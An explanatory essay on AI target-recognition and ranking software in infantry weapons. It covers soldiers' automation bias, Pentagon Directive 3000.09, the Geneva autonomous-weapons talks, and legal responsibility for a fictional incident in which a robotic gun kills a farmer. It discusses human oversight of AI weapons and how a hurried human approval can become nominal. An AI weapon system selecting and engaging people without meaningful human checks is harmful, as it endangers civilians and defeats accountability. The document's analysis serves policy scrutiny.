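In the earlier example of a village with 100 fighters and 1,900 civilians, half of the software's marks were wrong. A yard with two fighters and 38 civilians has the same proportion of fighters. Software that marks 95 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians would mark, on average, 1.9 of each there. The chance that it would mark at least one civilian is about 86 per cent.

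A soldier who checks each mark can remove many of these mistakes, but only if he is willing to disagree with the software. Suppose that, using his own eyes, he recognises 80 per cent of fighters and mistakes 20 per cent of civilians for fighters. Suppose also that his mistakes have nothing to do with the software's. These are the average numbers of people he would shoot at:

| How he decides | Fighters | Civilians |
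|---|---|---|
| Judges all 40 people himself, without software | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Shoots at everyone the software marks | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Judges each marked person and keeps to his own view | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Judges each marked person, but gives way to the software in two-thirds of disagreements | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The two-thirds figure is close to the rate at which Holbrook's online participants deferred to the machine, and the other figures are invented. By deferring, the soldier shoots at about 0.25 more fighters on average, but also at one more civilian. He still does far better than he would without the software.

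That last result depends on how well he judges targets unaided. If he mistakes only 2 per cent of civilians for fighters, he shoots at about 0.8 civilians without the software and 1.3 if he uses it and defers to it as often as before. If he used it but kept to his own judgement of the people it marked, he would hardly ever shoot at a civilian. Because the same software can help a poor judge of targets but make a good one worse, armies need to compare soldiers who use it with soldiers who don't, instead of testing the software alone.

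The assumption of unrelated mistakes also flatters the human check, especially when the soldier and the software use the same camera.

The soldier could not have known from the screen that half the marks were wrong, though if he shoots a marked farmer, an investigator might reasonably ask why he did not look harder. Somebody would have had to estimate how many fighters were in the area and work out from that how many marks were likely to be wrong. The commander and the people who tested the software were better placed to do this than a soldier with a few seconds to decide.

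### What might help

The best-supported approach is to tell people how reliable an aid is, but they need the right figure. The software in the yard does catch 95 per cent of fighters, but telling a soldier there only that would probably mislead him. He needs to know what share of its marks are right in that place, which changes whenever fighters arrive or villagers leave.

Showing an aid's reliability on the display may also help. In a third Canadian experiment, people told friend from enemy better when a graphic faded as the aid became less reliable. They relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was shown in the identification symbol instead of on a separate display. A sight could similarly fade a mark when the software's confidence is low, but this would help only if confidence is low when the software is likely to be wrong. If the software misidentified a farmer with high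 confidence, the sight would still show him with a solid mark.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training, along with better design and procedures. It cites earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An army could therefore put false marks into practice runs so that soldiers learn to refuse them, though none of these studies tested whether the lesson would last into combat. Bryant's project also found that knowledge of the enemy, the terrain and the local culture was a primary contributor to correct identification, but the aids proposed at the time did not provide that knowledge.

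More time helps only if a longer look reveals something new. Holbrook's participants could study the final image for as long as they liked, but they still deferred to the machine most of the time because the symbol they had to remember was no longer in the picture. An extra minute likewise does little to help an operator who has only a frozen, blurry picture.

### From a screen to a firefight

None of the participants in these experiments were under fire. Fear might make soldiers rely more on a machine, or ignore it and fire at anything that moves. In a related experiment described by Bryant, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. They were slightly more likely to mistake friendly or neutral people for enemies when the briefing warned of a general threat. A mark on a screen is also a warning to expect an enemy, so it might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test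 marks.

The tasks were also artificial. Holbrook and colleagues point out that theirs was not meant to reproduce real military targeting. It tested memory of a symbol, while a soldier can judge from clothing, movement and surroundings, which might make him more confident in his own view and harder to sway. In both their experiment and the cadet study, participants received advice on whatever they were already looking at, so neither could show how often people overlook a fighter because the software failed to mark him.

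Testing people in the field is difficult. Bryant's project planned a field evaluation of its model of how soldiers identify targets, but cancelled it because no suitable exercise allowed enough experimental control. Organisers had training goals to meet and did not want to change their plans. At a 2008 exercise in Florida, the forward air controllers, who were key decision-makers in identifying targets, provided no data because they were helping to run the event.

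No published experiment appears to have put infantry soldiers among role-playing civilians, with and without current recognition software, and counted how many civilians they shot. The Canadian-Dutch trial of shared marks came fairly close. It used infantrymen and simulated crowds, but people rather than software made the marks, and nobody reported how many civilians were shot. An army could run such a test with training weapons on the ranges where it already demonstrates these systems. If it fields a system without this test and a soldier shoots a marked farmer, the army will have trouble showing that a more careful soldier would have done better.

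## What United States policy and the Geneva talks require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, let alone with software that ranks targets for an infantry squad. American units must follow the law of war and a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. In Geneva, governments have discussed such weapons for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an international instrument. The directive and the talks both depend heavily on whether a person or a machine selects the target, which is hard to determine when software picks out a man and a soldier presses a button to approve.

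### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense (now the Department of War) first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The rewritten directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The glossary does not define "appropriate", so the right level can vary from one weapon to another. The requirement also concerns what a design allows. A robotic gun that shows its operator a clear picture and has a button for refusing targets allows him to exercise judgement, even if he approves every target it presents.

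Officials and commentators often say the directive requires a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) calls this a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias and was a Pentagon official in 2023. Campaigners want a stricter standard, meaningful human control, which would require people to understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be answerable for it.

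The directive divides weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, even if the operator can override it. Weapons therefore count as autonomous whether the human is on the loop or out of it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

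Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. ATLAS's column of pictures and the trigger that waits for a steady aim both fit this definition. Ranking software is a less clear fit, because the definition mentions "prioritizing selected targets", and a program may rank people before anyone has selected them. But the list of permitted functions is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could reasonably call such a program semi-autonomous as long as a person makes the final choice.

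An operator can also select several targets at once if they form a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of target. At the farm wall, the squad leader could approve the six men in the tree line as a group and let a robotic gun shoot them in whatever order its software set. If he instead approved "anyone carrying a rifle", the gun would no longer count as semi-autonomous. The definition does not settle what should happen if the man by the shed runs into the tree line while the gun is firing.

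### Which weapons escape senior review

Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. A similar group must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval if they are not meant to act autonomously in any mode. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, mainly those that fire at materiel (equipment rather than people) under an operator's supervision to defend a base or a vehicle, crewed or uncrewed.

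The classifications below are inferences from these definitions. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it does not discuss how it has reviewed particular weapons (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

| System | Probable class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| M157 sight | Semi-autonomous at most, since the soldier finds and selects every target | No |
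| Assisted trigger with target recognition | Semi-autonomous | No |
| ATLAS | Semi-autonomous | No |
| CNALT | Semi-autonomous, if it counts as part of a weapon | No |
| Fort Knox vehicles, if armed | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Bullfrog, with an operator approving each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Bullfrog in an automatic mode, defending a crewed vehicle against drones under supervision | Autonomous but exempt | No |
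| Bullfrog in an automatic mode against people | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drones that search an area and attack what they find, if US forces used them | Autonomous | Yes |

So most of the squad systems described here do not need senior review. The directive is much stricter when a gun in automatic mode targets people rather than drones, which matches the difference in risk. However, a gun in automatic mode that protects soldiers on foot from drones seems to fall outside the exemptions. It defends neither a base nor a vehicle, so under the directive's wording it would need senior review.

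A weapon's classification depends largely on how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons could act autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them in the semi-autonomous class. Bullfrog reportedly has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A commander who used such an autonomous mode against people without approval would break the directive, but the gun might not prevent it.

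Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials for a sensible reason. The class includes ordinary precision-guided weapons, and the officials cannot examine every sight and missile. The software is also only an aid if a soldier really chooses each target.

The weakness of the exemption is its assumption that the soldier makes a real choice. Holbrook's participants changed their identification more often than not when a robot disagreed with them, and an operator with four robots might have 2.5 seconds for each request. A gun whose operator decides under these conditions is in the same class as one whose operator spends a minute looking.

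### What an exempt weapon must still satisfy

The rest of the directive applies to semi-autonomous weapons too. The armed services must test them under realistic conditions, review their legality and certify that operators have learned to exercise judgement. They must also test later changes to make sure critical safety features still work. Under the directive, an American workshop could alter a gun's software near the front, as Ukrainians do, only if somebody tested the new version.

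Some of these requirements would help with problems in the earlier cases. The interface must show operators which actions they must take and which the system will take by itself, and give them clear feedback on the system's status. Such feedback might have helped the Patriot tactical director in 2003, who apparently did not realise which mode his batteries were in. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get new input from the operator. A robotic gun built to that rule should not keep firing under an old approval after it loses its link.

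The directive requires the technology and its data to be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit and explain them. An army could take "relevant personnel" to mean engineers and not the squad leader, so the directive does not clearly require a screen to show that the software gives the man by the shed only a 22 per cent chance of being a rocket gunner. It also sets no minimum time for a decision, no minimum certainty and no limit on the number of robots per operator.

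United States policy protects bystanders less explicitly from semi-autonomous weapons than from autonomous ones. Senior officials reviewing an autonomous weapon must verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". They do not make this check for semi-autonomous weapons, but the services must still design and test those weapons to reduce "unintended engagements", a term that includes unacceptable collateral damage.

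Even that term, which means force against people whom commanders or operators did not intend as targets, may not cover the shooting of the farmer. A better reading is that it does, because the squad leader intended to shoot a rocket gunner and shot somebody else. But he did intend to shoot that man when he pressed the button, so a service that read the term more narrowly could leave an approved killing out of its failure figures.

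An audit suggests that the Pentagon applies its AI guidelines unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of more than 300 projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's "responsible AI" tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The directive requires the services to monitor semi-autonomous weapons for changes that call for more testing. However, the sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten included tools as well as weapons.

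Reviews of counter-drone guns may also become quicker. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that gives lawyers 10 days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Shooting at people would be a different use, so a safety review of Bullfrog as a counter-drone gun should not settle whether it is safe to use against them.

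Under the same memo, an official who rejects a request must explain the refusal and sign it. ExecutiveGov reports no similar requirement for approvals. If there is none, a refusal will leave a clearer record than the approval of a faulty gun.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline for the update was 3 September.

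The January 2023 directive seems to be still in force, since no update appeared to be public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have issued a new version without publishing it. It cleared the 2023 version for public release but has recently withheld other targeting guidance.

The United States is moving ahead with its plans for using autonomous weapons. A new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

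The memorandum could support either a looser or a stricter directive. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that are reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. Targeting recommendations would cover a false mark in a rifle sight, which can lead a soldier to shoot a comrade with an ordinary rifle.

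NSPM-11 also has a passage headed "Accountability", which makes commanders at every level responsible for meeting obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. A commander could meet all of these obligations and still field a weapon that shoots civilians abroad.

### AI that acts while people monitor

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It did not release the document, but Bloomberg News read it and described it in an article that NDTV republished. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

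This would move the human from "in the loop", where he must approve the gun's fire, to "on the loop", where he only monitors it. If a squad leader were distracted for three seconds, the gun would fire instead of waiting for his approval.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any.

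The doctrine also proposes that AI could verify information by comparing data from several platforms. However, platforms can agree and still be wrong, as in 2003, when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement and the doctrine chapter can both be accurate, since the statement describes current practice and the chapter looks ahead. But the directive does not require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could change the practice without breaking its own policy, provided that senior officials approved any weapon that needed review.

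The phrase "critical operational decisions" is also open to interpretation. An official might count approving a shot as critical but not the ranking that put the farmer at the top of the list.

### Is targeting software a weapon?

CNALT is a tablet program that pairs targets with armed drones. The directive covers only weapon systems, so someone has to decide whether CNALT is a weapon, part of one, or neither.

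*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should count any software that selects and engages targets without a human operator as an autonomous weapon system, even if it only directs other weapons. The directive's test is whether a system can select and engage targets without further intervention. Software that commands other machines could meet that test, but the paper argues that in practice people apply the definition to the drone or the munition.

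CSIS urges the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner and warns that Russia is learning from the use of autonomy in Ukraine. But it is concerned that a definition limited to the munition leaves the software that makes the decision outside the rules on testing and accountability.

Tan, writing for the law and security site Just Security, agrees that people cannot settle on what "autonomous weapons" means, but thinks the definitions need an update, not an overhaul. The directive's existing text gives this view some support. It defines an operator as a person, so if a robotic gun fires only at targets its controller has approved, and an army lets a ranking program send the approvals, the gun no longer engages only targets that an operator has selected. Someone who looked only at the gun might still call it semi-autonomous.

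CSIS's definition would change less than it seems to for a squad in which a person still decides whether to fire. Software that ranks targets and waits for approval does not engage anyone without human intervention, so it still would not count as autonomous or need senior review. Treating it as a weapon would help, though, because the services would clearly have to test it, review its legality and give it an understandable interface.

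A House committee has proposed extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover a program that only draws up target lists, without anyone first having to decide whether the program is a weapon.

### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind, but none covers autonomous weapons.

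On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. The report contains elements that could form the basis of an international instrument but leaves the instrument's legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

American and Russian delegates had several safeguards removed before the experts agreed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. The most important would have required a person to verify any military target identified by AI before a strike. The delegates also had requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" removed, along with a provision on ethics.

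The verification requirement would have come closer than anything else in the reported talks to solving the problem of a farmer marked as a target. Some armies would have found it hard to accept, because a person may not have time to check every target when a Patriot battery faces a large missile salvo or a gun faces a swarm of drones. Governments could have kept the requirement for attacks on people and relaxed it for shooting down missiles and drones, much as the Pentagon's directive sets looser rules for targeting materiel than for targeting people.

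That defence does not explain why the word "reliably" was dropped. Three months earlier, NSPM-11 had required American national security agencies to adopt AI designed to be reliable. The United States evidently accepts reliability as a goal for its own weapons, so it may be objecting to an international rule that other governments could hold it to.

### Where the Geneva definition stops

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a definition close to the Pentagon's, covering any weapon that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* contrasts these weapons with AI-assisted systems, which may track targets or recommend an attack but leave the decision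 to fire with an operator. Most squad systems are AI-assisted.

The boundary is less clear when a person chooses a place and software chooses what to hit there. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and software then appears to have picked a target, thought to be propane tanks.

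If the operators had chosen the station as the target, the software only decided where to strike it, but if they had sent the drone to find something worth attacking, the software selected the target. Nobody could tell from the Nvidia computer in the wreckage which of these the operators had intended. The same doubt would arise if a squad leader told a robotic gun to "clear the yard".

### Two more years

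The convention's members met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Anews. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". Because the convention works by consensus, the majority could not impose its wording. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

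The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It pointed out that 163 states in a United Nations committee had supported a call for negotiations a month earlier. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down".

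Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She has a point, because the countries that build many of these weapons are still taking part. A treaty negotiated without them could be finished sooner but would not bind them. Keeping them in the talks means at least two more years without a specific rule, during which armies will field more robotic guns.

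### One gun under both sets of rules

Suppose an American squad has a robotic gun connected to a program that ranks targets. Recognition software marks a farmer by a shed as a target, the program ranks him first and assigns the gun to him, and the squad leader has three seconds to approve the shot. The gun also has an automatic mode, which the Army has approved only for shooting at drones near its vehicles.

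| | Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Geneva talks | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad leader approves each target | Testing, legal review and training; no senior review for this use | No binding rule | Outside its definition of an autonomous weapon |
| Automatic mode against drones | The same duties; exempt from senior review if an operator supervises and the gun defends a base or vehicle | No binding rule | Restrictions |
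| Automatic mode against people | Senior review before development and again before fielding | No binding rule | Ban |

Before the Army fielded the gun, acquisition officials should have recorded why it did not need senior review. After a shooting, this record might identify who decided that the squad leader's approval counted as selecting a target. The Army would also have had to test the gun, have lawyers review it, and certify that the squad leader had learned to use judgement with it. But it could have done all this without measuring how often soldiers approve firing on a civilian the system has marked when they have three seconds to decide.

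The Geneva talks would add nothing binding. Even if governments adopted the Red Cross's proposals in full, soldiers could still use the gun on people as long as they approved each target. The verification requirement the experts dropped might have helped, but only if governments had agreed that verifying a target means more than pressing the button to approve it.

Prompt Media reports that United Nations officials maintain that states and people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to take "appropriate care", which is the duty it places most directly on individuals. It assigns engineers' and testers' duties mostly to the organisations they work for. After the farmer's death, an investigator could easily ask whether the squad leader had taken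 enough care in his three seconds, but would have more trouble finding who had decided that three seconds were enough.

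## Who answers when the wrong person is shot

The incident described here is fictional, but each device in it resembles one an army has tested or a company has offered for sale.

A squad holds a farm wall under "weapons tight", so its soldiers may fire only at people they have positively identified as enemy. A sergeant leading a fire team sees a man beside a shed, 400 metres away, carrying something long. The sergeant can't tell what it is, so he marks the man through his sight so that somebody watches him. Recognition software estimates a 22 per cent chance that the man has a rocket launcher. A ranking program still puts him at the top of its list, because a rocket gunner would be so dangerous, and assigns him as a target to a robotic gun.

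The gun's operator sits in a vehicle behind the wall. A cropped picture appears on his screen with a button and the label "launcher, marked by squad". He has three seconds to press the button before the request expires, and he does. The gun fires six rounds and kills the man, a farmer carrying a hoe.

| Candidate for blame | What they decided | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant | To mark the man so that others would watch him | That the program counts every marked person as a suspected enemy |
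| Operator | To approve the shot | That the sergeant was unsure, and that the software's figure was 22 per cent |
| Squad leader | To let the operator approve shots without asking him | That the gun had turned towards the shed |
| Battalion commander | To give rocket gunners a very high value | How small a chance that value would make sufficient |
| Programme office (the officials who buy and test the gun) | To keep a three-second limit designed for shooting at drones | How often operators approve shots at civilians in three seconds, which it never tested |
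| Manufacturer | To count a mark as a sign of an enemy, and to leave the percentage off the screen | That sergeants also mark people they only want watched |
| State | To field the system and send the unit to the village | No single official knew all of the above |

### The duty to check

Soldiers have a legal duty to check whom they are shooting at. The main treaty rule, Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes the Protocol and customary law as the legal standard common to American, British and NATO policies on artificial intelligence in targeting.

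The operator decided on this attack, so the duty was his. He could verify very little in three seconds, and soldiers may normally rely on a comrade's report, which is what "marked by squad" appeared to be. But nobody had seen the man aim at anyone, and the operator could have held fire by letting the request expire, as is usually possible even when there is no time to check a target.

The people who planned the attack had much longer than three seconds. Article 57 also requires them to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack. The battalion commander could have allowed the gun to be used only against drones, or made its operator ask the squad leader before firing at a person. Both precautions were feasible the week before, though hardly any were once the picture appeared.

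Article 57 fits the programme office less well, because buying a gun is not planning an attack. Article 36 covers the purchase by requiring a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. That duty rests on the country, so an official who accepts a bad screen design does not personally breach it.

### Whose doubt counts

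Article 50 of the Protocol requires soldiers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Like "weapons tight", the rule forbids them to fire while that doubt remains, whereas the ranking program weighed the doubt against the danger.

The article doesn't specify how much doubt is required. It can't cover every doubt, or soldiers could hardly ever fire at a fighter out of uniform. But a 78 per cent chance that the man has no rocket launcher should count as doubt on any sensible reading, unless there is other reason to think he is a fighter.

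But the person who decided to fire may not have had this doubt. The sergeant was unsure, but his mark did not show it, and the label on the screen omitted the software's uncertainty figure. The operator saw a launcher that his comrades had apparently confirmed.

If one soldier had known both what the sergeant knew and what was in the software, he would have had to treat the farmer as a civilian. The army as a whole had that information, which is a good reason to hold the state responsible. But a criminal court tries individuals and considers what each of them knew.

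### The operator's mistake

Failing to check a target properly is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally. (The United States has not joined it either.) The Statute's general rules, which the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law* reproduces, normally require both intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person knows of a circumstance only if he is aware that it exists. The operator meant to shoot the man in the picture but did not know he was a civilian.

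Article 32 allows a mistake of fact as a defence only if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires, which this mistake does. The article does not explicitly require the mistake to be reasonable, so an operator who was foolish but honest seems to escape conviction, just as a careful one would.

If the operator had recognised the hoe and pressed the button anyway, he would have committed a war crime, and the program's ranking would not excuse him. Article 33 gives a narrow defence to some people who obey orders from a government or a superior, but the program is neither.

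The case is harder if the operator thought the man was probably a farmer but approved the shot because his unit criticises operators who refuse too often. Suspicion is weaker than awareness, so his guilt could be disputed. Article 50 would not settle the dispute, because it governs how soldiers must treat a person, and a prosecutor would still have to prove what the operator knew.

National military law may also punish carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty. A court would then need a standard of care to judge the operator by, and armies have written little about what it should be. The Cove's article describes a hypothetical officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The officer can reach two legal officers by radio, while the gun's operator had three seconds and no lawyer. Even for the officer, according to The Cove,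 published Australian doctrine sets no standard beyond the general test of what a reasonable commander would do.

The sergeant is even less likely to be guilty of a crime, since he only asked others to watch the man. But under Article 25, a person can commit a crime through somebody else, even if that person is innocent. If the sergeant had recognised the farmer, known how the program treats marks, and marked him in the hope that the gun would kill him, he could be guilty of a war crime that the operator unknowingly carried out.

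### No crime for the commander to answer for

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out command responsibility, which can make a commander guilty of crimes he took no part in. It applies only if the forces that committed the crimes were under his effective control and he knew or should have known about the crimes.

The "should have known" rule sets a lower standard than the awareness that Article 30 requires, but it applies only if a commander's forces have committed a crime. The operator's honest mistake was not a crime, and a gun cannot commit one. Neither the squad leader nor the battalion commander is therefore liable under the rule, however careless the battalion commander was in never asking how the ranking program works.

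A prosecutor might try to convict the commander directly. Article 30 treats a consequence as intended if the person is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Suppose half the people the software marks in a village are civilians, as in the earlier example, and operators approve 20 shots without being able to tell who is a civilian. The chance that none of the 20 targets is a civilian is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A commander who knew these figures and kept using the gun would be practically certain that it would kill civilians.

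The law allows incidental civilian deaths that are not excessive compared with the military advantage, and the commander could reply that soldiers expect some in every war. But the gun was aimed at the farmer himself, not at a target near him. Additional Protocol I also forbids methods of attack that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military objective, and a gun that hits exactly what it aims at might still fall under that ban if half its targets are civilians. Both arguments would be unusual, and a court might reject them.

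In the incident, the commander did not know how often the marks were wrong because nobody had measured it. Commanders have a better defence when they don't know this, which gives armies a bad incentive not to measure their software's mistakes.

Armies can act against a leader without a criminal conviction. The U.S. Army's manual makes the squad leader responsible for everything the squad does, so his superiors could reprimand him or remove him from his post. But he was watching the tree line when the gun fired, and the manual was written for squads whose members a leader could see and hear.

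### If the family sued

In an American court, the farmer's family could try to sue the government, which includes the programme office, or the manufacturer.

The claim against the government would almost certainly fail. In 1988, the USS Vincennes misidentified an airliner and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In the Ninth Circuit case *Koohi v. United States* (1992), victims' families sued the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air defence system. They argued that the crew had been negligent and that design defects in Aegis had contributed to the misidentification.

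The court held that judges can in principle hear claims about military mistakes, but that Congress has kept the government's immunity for wartime combat activities. The immunity applied whether or not the crew had acted carefully, because it depends on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance". The court also upheld the dismissal of the claims against the companies.

The Ninth Circuit gave three main reasons for the immunity. Congress did not want the fear of lawsuits to make soldiers cautious when they had to be bold. War harms so many innocent people that compensating only the victims of negligence would make little sense. And few Americans would want to punish soldiers for harm they caused while trying to save their own lives.

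The first and third reasons are strong for a rifleman under fire. They are much weaker for a programme office that kept a three-second limit without testing it, because its officials were in no danger and had time to be cautious. The immunity still covers their decision if the death arose from combat.

The manufacturer has a separate, narrow defence, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. *Boyle* protects a supplier from a design-defect claim only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

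In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court stressed the limits of that defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, had built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan and killed five people with it. The Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the bomb, sued the company, but lower courts dismissed his case because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court let him continue by six votes to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor was accused of doing.

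*Hencely* concerned supervision at a base rather than the design of a weapon, but its account of *Boyle* suggests how a court might treat the gun:

| Feature of the gun | Who chose it | Is the manufacturer protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests expire after three seconds | The programme office, in its specifications | Probably, if the company warned of the dangers it knew about |
| A mark counts as a sign of an enemy | The manufacturer; the contract did not mention it | Probably not |
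| The screen hides the percentage | The manufacturer, in the standard model it sells to everyone | Generally not |

The family would still have to prove that the design was defective and caused the death. The manufacturer would blame the operator and the commander. The three dissenting judges in *Hencely* objected that such trials lead juries to judge military decisions and force officers to hand over sensitive documents. In the farmer's case, those documents might include the value the commander assigned to rocket gunners.

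Congress could also change the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options ranging from restoring broad protection for contractors to removing it entirely.

Companies are likely to reconsider their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). A sensible manufacturer might now ask the army to approve each rule in its software. That would strengthen the company's legal defence, but it would also create a record of which official accepted the rule about marks.

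### The state

The Rome Statute's rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states, and a state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do. It cannot excuse itself by arguing that the information was split between the sergeant and the software.

The state might argue that its forces took every feasible precaution, which would make the death an accident rather than a breach of the Protocol. That argument is weak here because the state could have tested the gun with civilians in view, shown the operator the percentage and given him longer to decide.

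Legally, then, the state is the best candidate. But the farmer's family usually cannot bring an international claim themselves, so they would need their own government to bring one. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Such a payment would matter to the farmer's family, but they still would not know who decided that three seconds were enough.

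### A gap in responsibility

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be blamed for certain deaths caused by machines. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally blame people only for what they can foresee and control. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them. We also can't sensibly blame the machine itself.

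Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the programmer may have warned that it could choose badly, and the officer does not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that fighting a war justly requires somebody who can be held responsible for the deaths in it, partly out of respect for the people killed, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

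The argument is right about an important aspect of the farmer's death. His family could question all six of the people or organisations below state level in the table, and each could reasonably explain a small decision. None of their faults seems nearly as serious as the death.

The programme office could have predicted that the software would pick out some farmers, and could have estimated how many by testing it, even though nobody could have predicted that it would pick out this farmer on this morning. People who run a dangerous system can be responsible for its rate of mistakes without being able to predict each one.

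Sparrow's argument also concerns weapons that select targets themselves, but in this incident a person approved the shot. He could reply that a three-second approval is barely a choice. If so, whoever chose to make it that way is a candidate for blame.

### Whoever deploys the weapon

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the argument for a responsibility gap. He thinks it depends on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. A commander may be unable to steer the weapon's choices but still control whether anybody comes to harm, because that depends on whether he orders its use.

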